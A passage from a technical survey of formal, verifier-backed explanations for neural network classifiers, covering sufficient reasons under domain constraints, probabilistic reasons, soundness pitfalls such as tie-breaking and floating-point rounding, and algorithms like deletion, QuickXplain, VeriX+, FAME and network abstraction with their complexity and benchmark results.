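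The proposed remedy is to discard any reason whose possible inputs are all covered by another reason that covers more. In the two-feature case, "the first feature is 0" covers both (0,0) and (0,1), while "the second feature is 0" covers only (0,0), so the second reason is discarded. In the example network, the rule does not remove {2}, because some inputs with x2 = 1 have x3 below 1 and {1,3} does not cover those. The set {1,2} covers exactly the same possible inputs as {2}, so the preference for minimal sets selects {2}. Under this constraint, "x2 was enough" is true of every applicant who could exist, but it depends on the population as well as the network, which would reject an applicant with x2 = 1 and x1 = 0.

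A simple constraint is just one more condition for the solver and adds little work. Comparing coverage is harder. For the general classifiers that Cooper and Amgoud study, checking whether a set is sufficient is co-NP-complete, about as hard as other verification problems. Checking whether some other reason covers more is complete for a class one level higher, where problems would probably remain hard even with an instant solver for NP problems.

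A faster alternative is to check only the inputs in a dataset. The work then grows in proportion to the number of examples times the number of features, however complicated the classifier is, but the guarantee covers only those examples. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's cases, the classifier outputs 1 when the first two features are both 1 or the last two are. Their sample of six inputs contains none where the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, so the first feature looks sufficient alone. Two such explanations can also contradict each other. In a dataset without a platypus, one animal might be classified as a mammal because it feeds its young on milk, and another as a non-mammal because it lays eggs, but a platypus does both.

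For photographs, nobody can write down the constraints that make an input realistic. The usual substitute is a second model, an out-of-distribution detector, that labels each input as realistic or not. Amir and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, explaining a classifier on the inputs a detector accepts is at least as hard as explaining the detector. Suppose the classifier gives one class to a single input and the other class to everything else. A set of that input's features is then sufficient exactly when the detector rejects every other input that shares them, so whether the set is sufficient depends only on the detector.

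Adding a detector raises the complexity of finding explanations most for simple classifiers. A minimal sufficient reason for a decision tree takes polynomial time to find, but the problem becomes NP-hard when the detector is a neural network. For a linear classifier, finding a smallest sufficient reason goes from polynomial time to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Amir and colleagues show that the worst-case class does not change when the classifier is itself a neural network, although in practice the verifier still has to analyze two networks at once. The guarantee also doesn't cover real images that the detector wrongly excludes, because the proof skips them. Bassan, Eliav and Gur instead train the classifier on inputs that mix fixed and altered features, so that it becomes less sensitive to such inputs.

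### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Another response is to tolerate some exceptions. Given a probability distribution P over inputs and a threshold δ, a set S is a probabilistic sufficient reason if

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}\big(\kappa(x) = \kappa(v) \;\big|\; x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \geq \delta$$

Anchors estimates this probability by sampling, but a program can in principle compute it exactly. If there are finitely many inputs and each has nonzero probability, setting δ = 1 gives the ordinary sufficient reason.

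An ordinary sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added, but a probabilistic one may not. Suppose a classifier takes two bits, with all four inputs equally likely, and outputs 1 when x2 is 1 or x1 is 0. Three of the four inputs, including the instance (1,1), get output 1, so the empty set has probability 3/4 for that instance. Adding feature 1 fixes x1 at 1, which leaves (1,0) and (1,1). Only (1,1) gets output 1, so the probability falls to 1/2. With a threshold of δ = 0.7, the empty set is therefore a sufficient reason, but {1} is not.

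This breaks the simple test for minimality, which removes one feature at a time. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a decision tree that takes three bits and outputs 1 unless exactly two of them are 1. The instance is (1,1,1). Fixing all three bits gives output 1 with probability 1. Fixing any two gives it with probability 1/2, because the third bit decides the output. Fixing none gives 5/8, since five of the eight inputs have output 1. At δ = 5/8, a program that starts with all three features and tries to drop one would stop immediately and return all three, even though the empty set is enough.

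Arenas and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method finds minimal probabilistic reasons for decision trees, unless P = NP, although ordinary minimal reasons for the same trees are easy to find. They give a polynomial-time method for monotone trees, where changing a 0 to a 1 never turns a positive output negative. The example network is monotone in the same way, so with independent random features, fixing another feature at 1 never makes acceptance less likely. The network therefore could not serve as the counterexample here.

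*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies a global version, which draws an instance at random, fixes the features in S at that instance's values, and averages the probability that the class stays the same. Unlike the probability for a single decision, this average is proven never to fall when features are added. For the two-bit classifier, it is 0.625 with nothing fixed, 0.75 with either bit fixed, and 1 with both fixed. If P is a dataset, a minimal global reason can be found in polynomial time even for a neural network, while the version for a single decision remains NP-hard. But the global version identifies the features that usually determine the network's output, so it doesn't tell an applicant why they were rejected.

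The exceptions that δ = 0.99 permits may be scattered harmlessly, or they may all be applicants of one kind. The guarantee also depends on P, which is often chosen by assuming that the features are independent. This assumption brings back the impossible combinations that made the ordinary definition look too strict.

### What the proof rests on

Whatever the domain, a proof is about a mathematical description of the network, which can differ from the program that makes the decisions. Ties are easy to encode incorrectly. The example network rejects when the score is exactly 0. If someone encoded "accept" as a score of 0 or more, they could prove that {1} is sufficient at a radius of 0.75, where the lowest score is exactly 0. The proof would be valid for that description, but the network would reject (1, 0.25, 0.25).

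A bug of this kind turned up in PyXAI, a program that computes formal explanations for tree-based classifiers, not neural networks. In 2025 Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested it and reported that some of its explanations were not sufficient and many more were not minimal. PyXAI's developers confirmed and fixed one fault, which they describe in their reply, *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. When a random forest's vote was tied, the program applied the wrong tie-breaking rule, which sometimes led to incorrect explanations.

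PyXAI's developers attribute the remaining discrepancies to a difference in definitions. PyXAI builds explanations from the conditions inside the trees, such as "age is over 5", rather than from the instance's exact values. In an example from their reply, a patient aged 25 without a certain vaccine may receive a medicine. One of PyXAI's explanations is that the patient is over 5 and unvaccinated. Under the testers' definition, this is not minimal, because an age of exactly 25 guarantees the result alone. The developers also say that some of the reported errors disappear when the program is given the relationships between conditions, for instance that anyone over 30 is also over 5. Much of the dispute is therefore about what the program was supposed to prove, which testers have to settle before they can count bugs.

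Most proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer running the network rounds its results, and the order of operations affects the rounding. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A classifier that accepts sums above 0.6 would accept the first sum and reject the second. The order can vary with the hardware, the software library, and the number of inputs processed together.

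*No Soundness in the Real World* shows that this gap can be much larger than a rounding error. It presents networks designed to behave differently in different computing environments, and every verifier tested missed the bad behaviour of at least some of them. A proof about exact arithmetic therefore cannot rule out such behaviour in deployment, although these were deliberate attacks and do not show that ordinary networks often diverge from their proofs. Running the verifier at higher precision would not help, since the deployed network would still round in its own way. The paper suggests that verifiers will need strong assumptions about the deployment, such as a fixed order of operations. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already argued that a verifier that ignores rounding gives no safety guarantee against malicious inputs, and it suggested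 using quantized networks, which avoid floating-point numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the problem of certifying the rounded computation itself.

The guarantee also depends on the verifier, a large program that can have bugs. One remedy is to have the verifier produce a certificate that a much smaller program can check. For the claim that {1} is sufficient at a radius of 0.6, the certificate could be short. A ReLU's output is never below its input, so with x1 = 1 the score is at least x2 + x3 − 0.5. Within the box, x2 ≥ 0.4 and x3 ≥ 0.4. Adding these inequalities gives a score of at least 0.3, and the checker only has to confirm the addition. When a verifier splits a problem into branches, the certificate needs a list of inequalities for each branch and can become very long. Minimality is easier to certify because it takes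 only one counterexample for each member of the set. Here the network rejects (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), which shows that x1 cannot be dropped.

Marques-Silva notes some existing work on certifying formal explainers, and argues that the explainers' guarantees only matter if someone can check the programs for bugs. A certificate removes the need to trust the solver's search, but checking it would not have revealed the tie-breaking error if the checker had started from the same wrong description of the forest.

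## Computing a minimal sufficient reason with a verifier

The example network has only eight sets of features, few enough to check by hand. A 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ sets, so a program can test only a tiny fraction of them. It can still find a minimal sufficient reason with one verifier call per pixel, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, but finding a smallest sufficient reason is much harder.

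### One query per set

To test whether a set S is sufficient, a program uses the verifier to search for an input in the domain that agrees with the instance on S but gets a different class. S is sufficient exactly when no such input exists. When there are more than two classes, the program repeats the search for each other class.

The solver needs the network as a list of constraints. In their 2019 work, Ignatiev and colleagues tried two kinds of solver. A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver handles linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be true. Everything in the network is already linear except the ReLU units. For these they used an encoding by Fischetti and Jo, which gives each unit an output y, an extra variable t and a yes-or-no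 variable z:

$$a \cdot x + b = y - t, \qquad y \geq 0,\; t \geq 0,\; z \in \{0,1\}$$

$$z = 1 \rightarrow y \leq 0, \qquad z = 0 \rightarrow t \leq 0$$

Here a·x + b is the unit's weighted sum. If z is 1, then y is 0 and the sum equals −t, so the unit is off. If z is 0, then t is 0 and y equals the sum, so the unit is on. Without z, the solver could write a sum of −0.2 as 0.8 − 1 and give the unit an output of 0.8, when the real unit would output 0.

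To test whether {3} is sufficient for accepting (1,1,1) at a radius of 0.6, the program looks for a solution to these constraints, together with the conditions on z1 and z2:

$$x_3 = 1, \quad 0.4 \leq x_1 \leq 1, \quad 0.4 \leq x_2 \leq 1$$

$$x_1 + x_2 - 1 = y_1 - t_1, \qquad x_1 + x_3 - 1 = y_2 - t_2$$

$$y_1 + y_2 - 0.5 \leq 0$$

The last line requires the network to reject. With x3 fixed, the program has a solution at x1 = x2 = 0.4. The first unit is off, with t1 = 0.2, and the second outputs 0.4, so the score is −0.1 and {3} is not sufficient. If the program fixes x1 instead, the score is at least 0.3, which violates the last line. The program then has no solution, so {1} is sufficient.

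### Deletion

The standard way to find a minimal reason is to start with every feature fixed and try to free them one at a time:

1. Let S be the set of all features, and choose an order in which to try them.
2. Take the next feature i and ask the verifier whether S without i is sufficient.
3. If it is, remove i from S. If it is not, keep i.
4. When every feature has had one turn, return S.

The method is older than explainable AI. Chinneck and Dravnieks published a version in 1991 for finding the cause of a contradiction in a system of linear constraints. *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (2024) describes the algorithms for abductive explanations as imitations of those for finding minimal unsatisfiable subsets, which are sets of formulas that cannot all be true together but can be if any one is removed.

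The returned set is sufficient because the program removes a feature only after the verifier has proved that the remaining ones are enough. To see that the set is also minimal, take any feature i in it. When the program tried removing i, the other features in S were not enough. The program has only removed features since then, and removing features from an insufficient set cannot make it sufficient, so the final set without i is also insufficient. The program therefore needs only one pass over the features.

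On the example network at (1,1,1), with a radius of 0.6, two orders give different results:

| Order | Feature tried | Features still fixed | Lowest score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | x1 | {2,3} | 0.3 | free x1 |
| | x2 | {3} | −0.1 | keep x2 |
| | x3 | {2} | −0.1 | keep x3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | x2 | {1,3} | 0.9 | free x2 |
| | x3 | {1} | 0.3 | free x3 |
| | x1 | none | −0.5 | keep x1 |

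The first order ends at {2,3} and the second at {1}. Both sets are minimal, but only {1} is smallest. The difference in size can be much larger. Suppose the network had 100 features and 99 units, one for each pairing of x1 with another feature, and rejected an input of all zeros. Over the whole feature space, the minimal reasons for that rejection would be {1} and the set of all 99 other features. Deletion would return the 99 features if it tried removing x1 first, and {1} otherwise.

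A program can find any minimal reason by deletion if it tries to free that reason's members last, because it will free everything else first. Some order therefore leads to a smallest reason, but nobody knows that order in advance.

The proof of minimality assumes a complete verifier. If an incomplete one returns "unknown", the program has to keep the feature, so the result is still sufficient but may be longer than necessary. Wu, Wu and Barrett measured this in *VeriX* (2022), using a tool of the same name that runs deletion within a radius. On MNIST, a standard dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, switching to an incomplete verifier increased the average explanation size from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels and cut the time from 175 to 106 seconds. On images of traffic signs, with a radius a tenth as large, the explanations grew only from 357 to 385 pixels and the time hardly changed.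 The incomplete verifier also let them explain a network with 106,416 ReLU units, though each explanation took almost two and a half hours.

With a complete verifier, the program gets a counterexample for each feature it has to keep. In the first trace, these are (0.4, 0.4, 1) for x2 and (0.4, 1, 0.4) for x3. VeriX returns such counterexamples along with the explanation, so a user can see how the decision could change if each feature were free.

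### Choosing the order

A sensible order starts with the features that seem to matter least. VeriX changes one pixel at a time, either setting it to zero or reversing its brightness, and records how much the network's confidence in its answer drops. It then tries to free each pixel in turn, starting with the one that caused the smallest drop. In the example network, setting x1 to 0 lowers the score by 2, while setting x2 or x3 to 0 lowers it by 1. The order is therefore x2, x3, x1, which leads to the smallest reason at a radius of 0.6.

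On MNIST, this order gave explanations averaging 180.6 pixels, compared with 294.2 for a random order. On the traffic signs the reduction was smaller, from 383.5 pixels to 357.0. *FAME* objects that the approach is circular, since choosing a good order requires knowing which features are important, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. This is a fair objection about length, but a poor order cannot make the explanation wrong, because the verifier still checks every step.

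A follow-up tool, VeriX+, replaces the confidence test with one that takes the radius into account. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that setting a pixel to zero can change it by far more than the radius allows. VeriX+ instead lets one pixel vary within the radius, computes a lower bound on the score of the predicted class, and tries the pixels with the highest bounds first. For a convolutional network that classifies traffic signs, this reduced the average explanation from 569 to about 356 pixels. On MNIST, the reduction was only about 4 or 5 percent. Wu, Li and colleagues suspect that the MNIST explanations were already close to the smallest possible, but they did not compute the smallest ones to check.

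Both orders come from testing pixels separately, so they can miss pixels that matter only in combination. With a radius of 1, the example network still accepts if either x2 or x3 is free, but not if both are. For the same reason, a program cannot test all the features separately and then free every one that passed.

The length of an explanation can be informative. On one MNIST network, Wu and colleagues found that explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct classifications and 399 for incorrect ones. These averages exclude images with an empty explanation, which made up 4 percent of correctly classified images before the network was trained to resist adversarial examples and 52.3 percent after.

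Wu, Wu and Barrett also compared VeriX with Anchors, the sampling-based method, whose explanations on MNIST averaged 495 pixels but took only 13 seconds. When they overlaid each of 100 anchors with 1,000 other images, only 37 anchors kept their class every time. They list VeriX's explanations as 100 percent robust, but that figure refers to changes of at most 5 percent in each pixel. An overlay can change a pixel much more, so the two figures aren't comparable.

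### Testing features in batches

Deletion makes one call for each feature, even if most features don't matter. VeriX+ can instead test half of the features at once. If the class cannot change with the whole half free, a single call rules out hundreds of pixels from the explanation. Otherwise, the program splits the half in two and tries again, down to single features if necessary. It goes through the features in the same order as deletion, so it returns the same explanation. For the order 1, 2, 3 at a radius of 0.6, it first tries to free x1 and x2 together, fails, and then tests x1, x2 and x3 in turn. It returns {2,3} after four calls, one more than deletion.

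QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004 for systems with too many constraints, also splits the features in half. The difference is that if it cannot free the first half, it tries to free the second half before looking more closely at the first. With the same order and radius, it goes through these steps:

1. It tries to free x1 and x2 together, which fails because {3} is not sufficient.
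2. It tries to free x3, which works because {1,2} is sufficient.
3. It tries to free x1 as well, which fails because {2} is not sufficient.
4. It tries to free x2 instead, which works because {1} is sufficient.
5. It tries to free x1 too, which fails.

The result is {1}, whereas deletion in the same order ends at {2,3}. QuickXplain often finds shorter explanations this way, but it doesn't guarantee a smallest one.

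The number of calls depends on how many features the program can free. In the table, n is the number of features:

| Method | Calls if all features can be freed | Calls if none can be freed |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | n | n |
| Binary search | 2 | fewer than 2n |
| QuickXplain | ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 | 2(n − 1) |

For a 784-pixel image, QuickXplain needs 10 calls in the first case and 1,566 in the second. Wu and colleagues describe the second case as the worst, but mixed cases can take more calls. The trace above took five calls for three features, while the formula for the second case gives four. The fifth call was unnecessary because step 1 had already shown that x1 and x2 cannot both be free.

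Not all calls take equally long, and one call can involve several solver queries, since the predicted class has to beat every rival. VeriX+ checks the rivals with the highest scores first. If the class can change at all, it will usually change to one of these, so the program can stop early. The results for the convolutional traffic-sign network show the effect of each improvement:

| Order | Search | Average pixels | Average seconds |
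|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | one by one | 569.0 | 1,897.6 |
| Confidence | one by one, likeliest rivals first | 569.0 | 1,312.7 |
| Confidence | binary search | 569.0 | 394.0 |
| Confidence | QuickXplain | 506.0 | 466.4 |
| Lower bounds | binary search | 355.8 | 251.0 |
| Lower bounds | QuickXplain | 355.3 | 330.1 |

With the better order, QuickXplain shortens explanations by only half a pixel on average compared with binary search, and it takes 79 seconds longer. Binary search with that order is the better choice here because its explanations are 37 percent shorter than the original ones and take about an eighth of the time to compute.

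### Finding or bounding the smallest reason

Ignatiev and colleagues used much the same loop to find a smallest reason exactly as the one that lists every reason. The program keeps a list of feature sets, which starts empty, and proposes a smallest set that contains at least one feature from each set on the list. If the proposal has a counterexample, the program adds the set of features that the counterexample changed to the list and makes a new proposal. It stops at the first sufficient proposal.

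At a radius of 0.6, the first proposal is the empty set. It fails at (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), so the next proposal must contain at least one of the three features. Suppose the program tries {2}, which fails at (0.4, 1, 0.4), and then {3}, which fails at (0.4, 0.4, 1). The list is now {1,2,3}, {1,3} and {1,2}. Only x1 belongs to all three sets, so the program proposes {1}, which is sufficient. No sufficient reason is smaller, because every sufficient reason shares a feature with every set on the list, and the program always proposes a smallest set that does so. But the list can grow exponentially long before a proposal succeeds.

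Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, settle for limits on the smallest size. One part of their program runs deletion, and the size of the set it has reached is an upper bound. A second part, running in parallel, looks for single features and pairs of features that can change the class. Every sufficient reason must contain all such single features and at least one member of each pair. They therefore compute

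$$\text{lower bound} = |\text{singles}| + |\text{smallest set that hits every pair}|$$

where the pairs leave out any feature that can change the class alone. At a radius of 0.6, the pairs are {1,2} and {1,3}, and x1 hits both, so the lower bound is 1. If deletion has returned {2,3}, the user knows that it is at most twice the smallest size. If it has returned {1}, the bounds meet and prove that {1} is smallest. At a radius of 1, x1 can change the class alone and {2,3} is a pair, so the lower bound is 2, which is again exact.

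The lower bound is uninformative when many features must change together to alter the class. At a radius of 0.4, all three features of the example network must change together, so the program finds no singles or pairs and the bound is 0. In the earlier network that accepts if 21 features add up to more than 10.5, the bound is also 0, although the smallest reason for accepting an input of all ones has 11 features. Bassan and Katz expect singles and pairs to be common in practice because neural networks are sensitive to small changes, including attacks on a single pixel.

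Finding the single features that can change the class takes n verifier calls, and finding the pairs takes up to n(n − 1)/2 more, or 306,936 for a 784-pixel image. These calls are usually quick because the verifier only has to consider one or two free features. Deletion can then skip any feature that can change the class alone. Choosing the smallest set with at least one feature from every pair is the minimum vertex cover problem, which is hard, but solvers often handle it quickly.

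### How hard the problems are

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, classified several of these problems for ReLU networks with yes-or-no features. The table adds the number of calls for a minimal reason and a result on probabilistic reasons:

| Problem | Difficulty | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | coNP-complete | A counterexample quickly proves that it is not, but proving that it is may take an exhaustive search |
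| Find a minimal reason | at most n sufficiency checks | The number of calls is manageable, but each call may be slow |
| Is there a reason with at most k features? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | The search probably remains hard even with an instant verifier |
| Can changing at most k features change the class? | NP-complete | A single example proves that it can |
| How many inputs get a given class with these features fixed? | #P-complete | The program has to count inputs, and one example settles nothing |
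| Is there a probabilistic reason with at most k features? | NP^PP-hard | The program has to search through sets and estimate a probability precisely for each |

Finding a smallest reason is harder than finding a minimal one because features interact. In a linear model, freeing a feature lowers the worst possible score by the same amount whatever else is free, so a program that frees the features with the smallest effects first always finds a smallest reason. Barceló and colleagues confirm that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for such models. In a ReLU network, the effect of freeing one feature depends on which others are already free, so no fixed ranking is reliable.

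Wäldchen and colleagues proved the result for probabilistic reasons in 2021, for classifiers written as logical formulas. Bassan and colleagues note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that it extends to neural networks. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee a probabilistic reason for a single decision within any fixed factor of the smallest size. This does not conflict with the bounds of Bassan and Katz, who study ordinary reasons and can bound an explanation's ratio to the smallest size only after computing the explanation.

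These complexity classes describe the worst case. Real networks can be much easier to verify, but proof times can differ greatly between two networks of the same size, and complexity theory does not predict which will be slow.

### The experiments of 2019 and later progress

Ignatiev and colleagues first tested deletion on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features, including medical records and the votes of US Congress members. Each network had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units, and the freed features could take any value. The experiments ran on a laptop, with a total limit of 30 minutes to explain all the examples in a dataset.

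Computing a minimal reason with the MILP solver took less than a second on average for every dataset. The SMT solver was slower on most of them, averaging 5.08 seconds on a back pain dataset, compared with 0.85 seconds for the MILP solver. The average reason contained between 28.5 and 86.7 percent of the features, depending on the dataset. For some decisions, the minimal reason included every feature.

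Smallest reasons were only slightly shorter than minimal ones. For a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, they averaged 9.4 features instead of 11.4, but each took 2.89 seconds to compute instead of 0.06. On three datasets, the program could not find smallest reasons for all the examples in time. Ignatiev and colleagues concluded that the extra effort was of questionable value.

They also trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden units to tell two handwritten digits apart. Computing a minimal reason took 52.86 seconds on average, and the reason contained about 64 percent of the 784 pixels, or roughly 500. The SMT solvers found none within an hour, and neither kind of solver found a smallest one. Freeing the outer pixels first, instead of working from the top down, produced an explanation nearer the centre of the image.

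In 2026, Marques-Silva judged that unrestricted explanations of neural networks had not observably improved since these experiments. That judgement is harsh but largely fits the evidence. One of the MNIST networks used to test VeriX+ has two hidden layers of ten units and is no larger than the largest network from 2019. VeriX+ explains this network's decisions in 28.4 seconds using about 180 pixels, but each pixel outside the explanation may change by only 5 percent. Because of this limit, and because the task involves ten digits instead of two, the shorter explanations cannot be credited to a better algorithm alone.

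Bassan and Katz address the unrestricted problem, letting freed features take any value, and report that their program often ran 40 percent faster than existing tools on images of digits and clothing. That speedup is useful, but it does not allow for a much larger network, because each additional ReLU unit can double the number of cases to check. VeriX can compute an unrestricted reason if the radius covers the full range of brightness, and Wu, Wu and Barrett did this for an image of a 0. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) keeps the full ranges of the 2019 definition and tries to make the method faster, while *Slice and Explain* (2026) uses bounds to help the solver.

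## Methods for larger networks

Deletion requires one verifier query per feature, and each query covers the whole network. On a large network, even one exact answer can take too long, so a better feature order or search method helps only to a limited extent. Researchers have tried replacing exact answers with quick, conservative bounds, running the proof on a smaller network, and training the network to output its own sufficient reason. The first two methods still prove sufficiency, though often not minimality, while the reasons a trained network outputs come without a proof.

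### Freeing many features with one linear bound

Many incomplete verifiers decide whether a property holds by computing a linear lower bound on the network's margin over the domain. This bound also shows how much each feature could contribute to a change of class. *FAME* uses that information to free many features at once.

For the example network, one such formula comes from the fact that ReLU(z) is never less than z:

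$$s \;\geq\; (x_1 + x_2 - 1) + (x_1 + x_3 - 1) - 0.5 \;=\; 2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2.5$$

At (1,1,1) the right-hand side is 1.5, and the program can free any set of features whose contributions add up to less than that. Lowering x1 by ε contributes 2ε, and lowering x2 or x3 by ε contributes ε. At a radius of 0.4, the contributions are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. All three add up to 1.6, which is too much, but any two add up to at most 1.2, so the program can free any two features and keep the third. This gives {1}, {2} and {3}, the same minimal reasons that exact checking finds at this radius.

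With more classes, there is one formula and one budget for each rival. Let p be the predicted class and i a rival. The verifier supplies a linear upper bound on the rival's lead, f_i − f_p. Let b_i be the value of this bound at the instance, and c_ij the most that feature j can add to it within the domain. The batch certificate for a set A of freed features is

$$\Phi(A) = \max_{i \neq p}\Big(b_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij}\Big)$$

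If Φ(A) is negative, no rival class can match the predicted class's score, so the features outside A are a sufficient reason. *FAME* also accepts Φ(A) = 0, which would be a mistake for the example network because that network rejects at a score of exactly 0.

Freeing as many features as possible is now a knapsack problem, in which one packs as many items as possible without exceeding a weight limit:

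$$\max \sum_j y_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j c_{ij}\, y_j \leq -b_i \;\text{ for every rival } i, \qquad y_j \in \{0,1\}$$

With two classes there is only one limit, and it is optimal to free the features that use the least of it first. At a radius of 0.6, x1, x2 and x3 in the example network use 1.2, 0.6 and 0.6 of the limit, respectively. The program frees x2 and x3 and returns {1}, the smallest reason, whereas deletion in the order 1, 2, 3 returned {2,3}.

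With several rivals the problem is NP-hard, so *FAME* uses a greedy rule. For each feature, it calculates the largest share of any rival's budget that the feature would use, then frees the feature with the smallest such share. In an example from the paper, the budgets against two rivals are 10 and 20, and three features would use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of them. Their largest shares are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, so the rule frees the third feature and then the first. Freeing the second as well would bring the total for the first rival to 12, which exceeds its budget of 10, so that feature stays fixed. In a single round on four image classifiers, the rule freed almost as many features as an exact solver (the difference was fewer than nine on average) and ran roughly 9 to 13 times as fast.

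How many features the program can free depends on which lower bound it uses for ReLU. The bound ReLU(z) ≥ 0 is also valid, but it gives only s ≥ −0.5. Freeing a feature does not lower this bound on s, but the bound is already negative, so the program cannot free any feature. It cannot even confirm that the network accepts (1,1,1), where the true score is 1.5.

The better bound depends on the values a unit can take. If a unit is on throughout the domain, z is exact. But at a radius of 0.6 with every feature free, x1 + x2 − 1 runs from −0.2 to 1, and neither z nor 0 matches the ReLU over the whole range. These errors build up in a deep network.

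*FAME* therefore starts with a smaller domain in which at most m features may change at once. In the example, if only one feature may fall by 0.6, x1 + x2 − 1 is at least 0.4 and both units stay on. Bounds for this domain can justify freeing up to m features. The program tries different values of m, frees the largest set it finds, and recomputes the bounds for inputs in which those features and at most m others may change. When it can't free another batch, it tests the remaining features one at a time with the same kind of bound.

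The resulting set is sufficient for the real network within the chosen radius. *FAME* calls it an "abstract minimal explanation", meaning that these bounds cannot justify freeing any single member. An exact verifier might still free some of them.

### Speed, size and distance from a minimal reason

The *FAME* experiments used fully connected (FC) and convolutional (CNN) networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The last two columns show the results after VeriX+, the exact method with batched queries, completed the explanations.

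| Network | VeriX+: size | Seconds | FAME: size | Seconds | FAME, then VeriX+: size | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280.2 | 13.9 | 225.1 | 8.8 | 224.4 | 13.7 |
| MNIST-CNN | 159.8 | 56.7 | 122.1 | 5.6 | 113.5 | 33.8 |
| GTSRB-FC | 313.4 | 56.2 | 332.7 | 5.3 | 332.7 | 9.3 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338.3 | 185.0 | 322.4 | 7.4 | 322.4 | 138.1 |

*FAME* was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks, by a factor of 25 on the last. Its explanations were shorter on three of them, even though VeriX+ aims for minimal ones. This is possible because a minimal explanation is not necessarily the smallest. On GTSRB-FC, *FAME*'s explanations were 6 percent longer, despite the paper's statement that they are consistently smaller. It is also odd that a single round on that network left 243 features on average and repeated rounds left 333, since extra rounds should only free more features.

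To find out how far its result is from a minimal reason, *FAME* runs an adversarial attack for each remaining feature, with that feature freed as well. If the attack changes the class, the feature must stay fixed. These attacks can run in parallel, because a feature that must stay fixed must also stay fixed when more features are free. VeriX+ then checks the features whose attacks did not change the class.

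On average, the attacks left 44 features unsettled for MNIST-FC and 104 for MNIST-CNN. The paper presents these numbers as the distance to minimality, but they look more like upper limits on it. VeriX+ then removed only 0.7 features for MNIST-FC and 8.6 for MNIST-CNN, and almost none on the traffic-sign networks. If VeriX+ could settle most of its queries, *FAME*'s sets were therefore much closer to minimal than the reported distances suggest.

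The hardest test was ResNet-2B, a network with five convolutional layers that classifies the 32-by-32-pixel colour photos of the CIFAR-10 dataset. With a radius of 2/255, a single round of *FAME* freed an average of only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 and took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor. The paper also gives an average of 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, but does not reconcile the two figures. Either way, the explanation keeps more than half of the picture. It is still a proved explanation, which exact methods could not produce for this network before running out of time or memory.

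### Proving sufficiency on a smaller network

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce the number of units, whereas linear bounds keep every unit and simplify what it does. The method merges units that behave alike on the inputs in question, such as sigmoid units (whose outputs lie between 0 and 1) that all stay close to 1. The next layer receives the range of values that the merged units could have produced. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's score. If the predicted class's range lies above all the others, the feature set is sufficient for the original network too.

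In the example network, when x1 is fixed and the radius is 0.6, each unit's output stays between 0.4 and 1. Replacing both units with the range 0.8 to 2 gives a score between 0.3 and 1.5, so {1} is sufficient. The replacement loses no precision here because both units reach their lowest outputs at the same input.

Merging usually loses precision. The paper illustrates this with a network that has three features and three hidden units, using a simplified form of merging that is not sound in general. The network predicts class 2. With only the third feature fixed, merging all three units gives class 2 a range of 17 to 59 and class 1 a range of 4 to 28. These ranges overlap, so they don't show whether the third feature is sufficient for the prediction. Merging only two units narrows the ranges to 37 to 55 for class 2 and 8 to 22 for class 1, which is enough to show that it is.

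The full method, known as abstraction and refinement, works through the features as deletion does:

1. Take the next feature and build a reduced network, starting with 10 percent of the units.
2. If the reduced network proves that the other fixed features are sufficient, free this one.
3. If not, take the counterexample and run it through the original network. If the class really changes, keep the feature.
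4. If the class does not change, the counterexample came from the merging. Add back another 10 percent of the units and try again.

Given enough time, this method returns the same explanation as deleting features one at a time in the same order. The proof of minimality assumes that the verifier can settle every query once all the units have been restored. CORA, the verifier used in these experiments, encloses a network's outputs in sets that may be too large, so some features may remain in the explanation only because CORA failed to prove that they could be removed.

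| Dataset | Seconds, full network | Seconds, with merging | Time limit (s) | Size at limit, full network | Size at limit, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 | 122 | 100 | 408.7 | 204.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 | 1,181 | 1,000 | 448.7 | 308.2 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 | 10,235 | 10,000 | 502.4 | 230.6 |

Merging cut the time by between 36 and 56 percent. The explanations differ in size because of the time limits, since both methods would eventually reach the same set and merging reaches it sooner. Queries on heavily reduced networks finish quickly but leave more cases unsettled. On the traffic signs, an average query took 1.9 seconds with 10 percent of the units and 15.7 seconds with 90 percent. With the MNIST time limit, using 10 percent of the units throughout left 507 pixels, 50 percent left 286, and 90 percent left 373. Starting with few units and adding more only when necessary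 did better than any of these.

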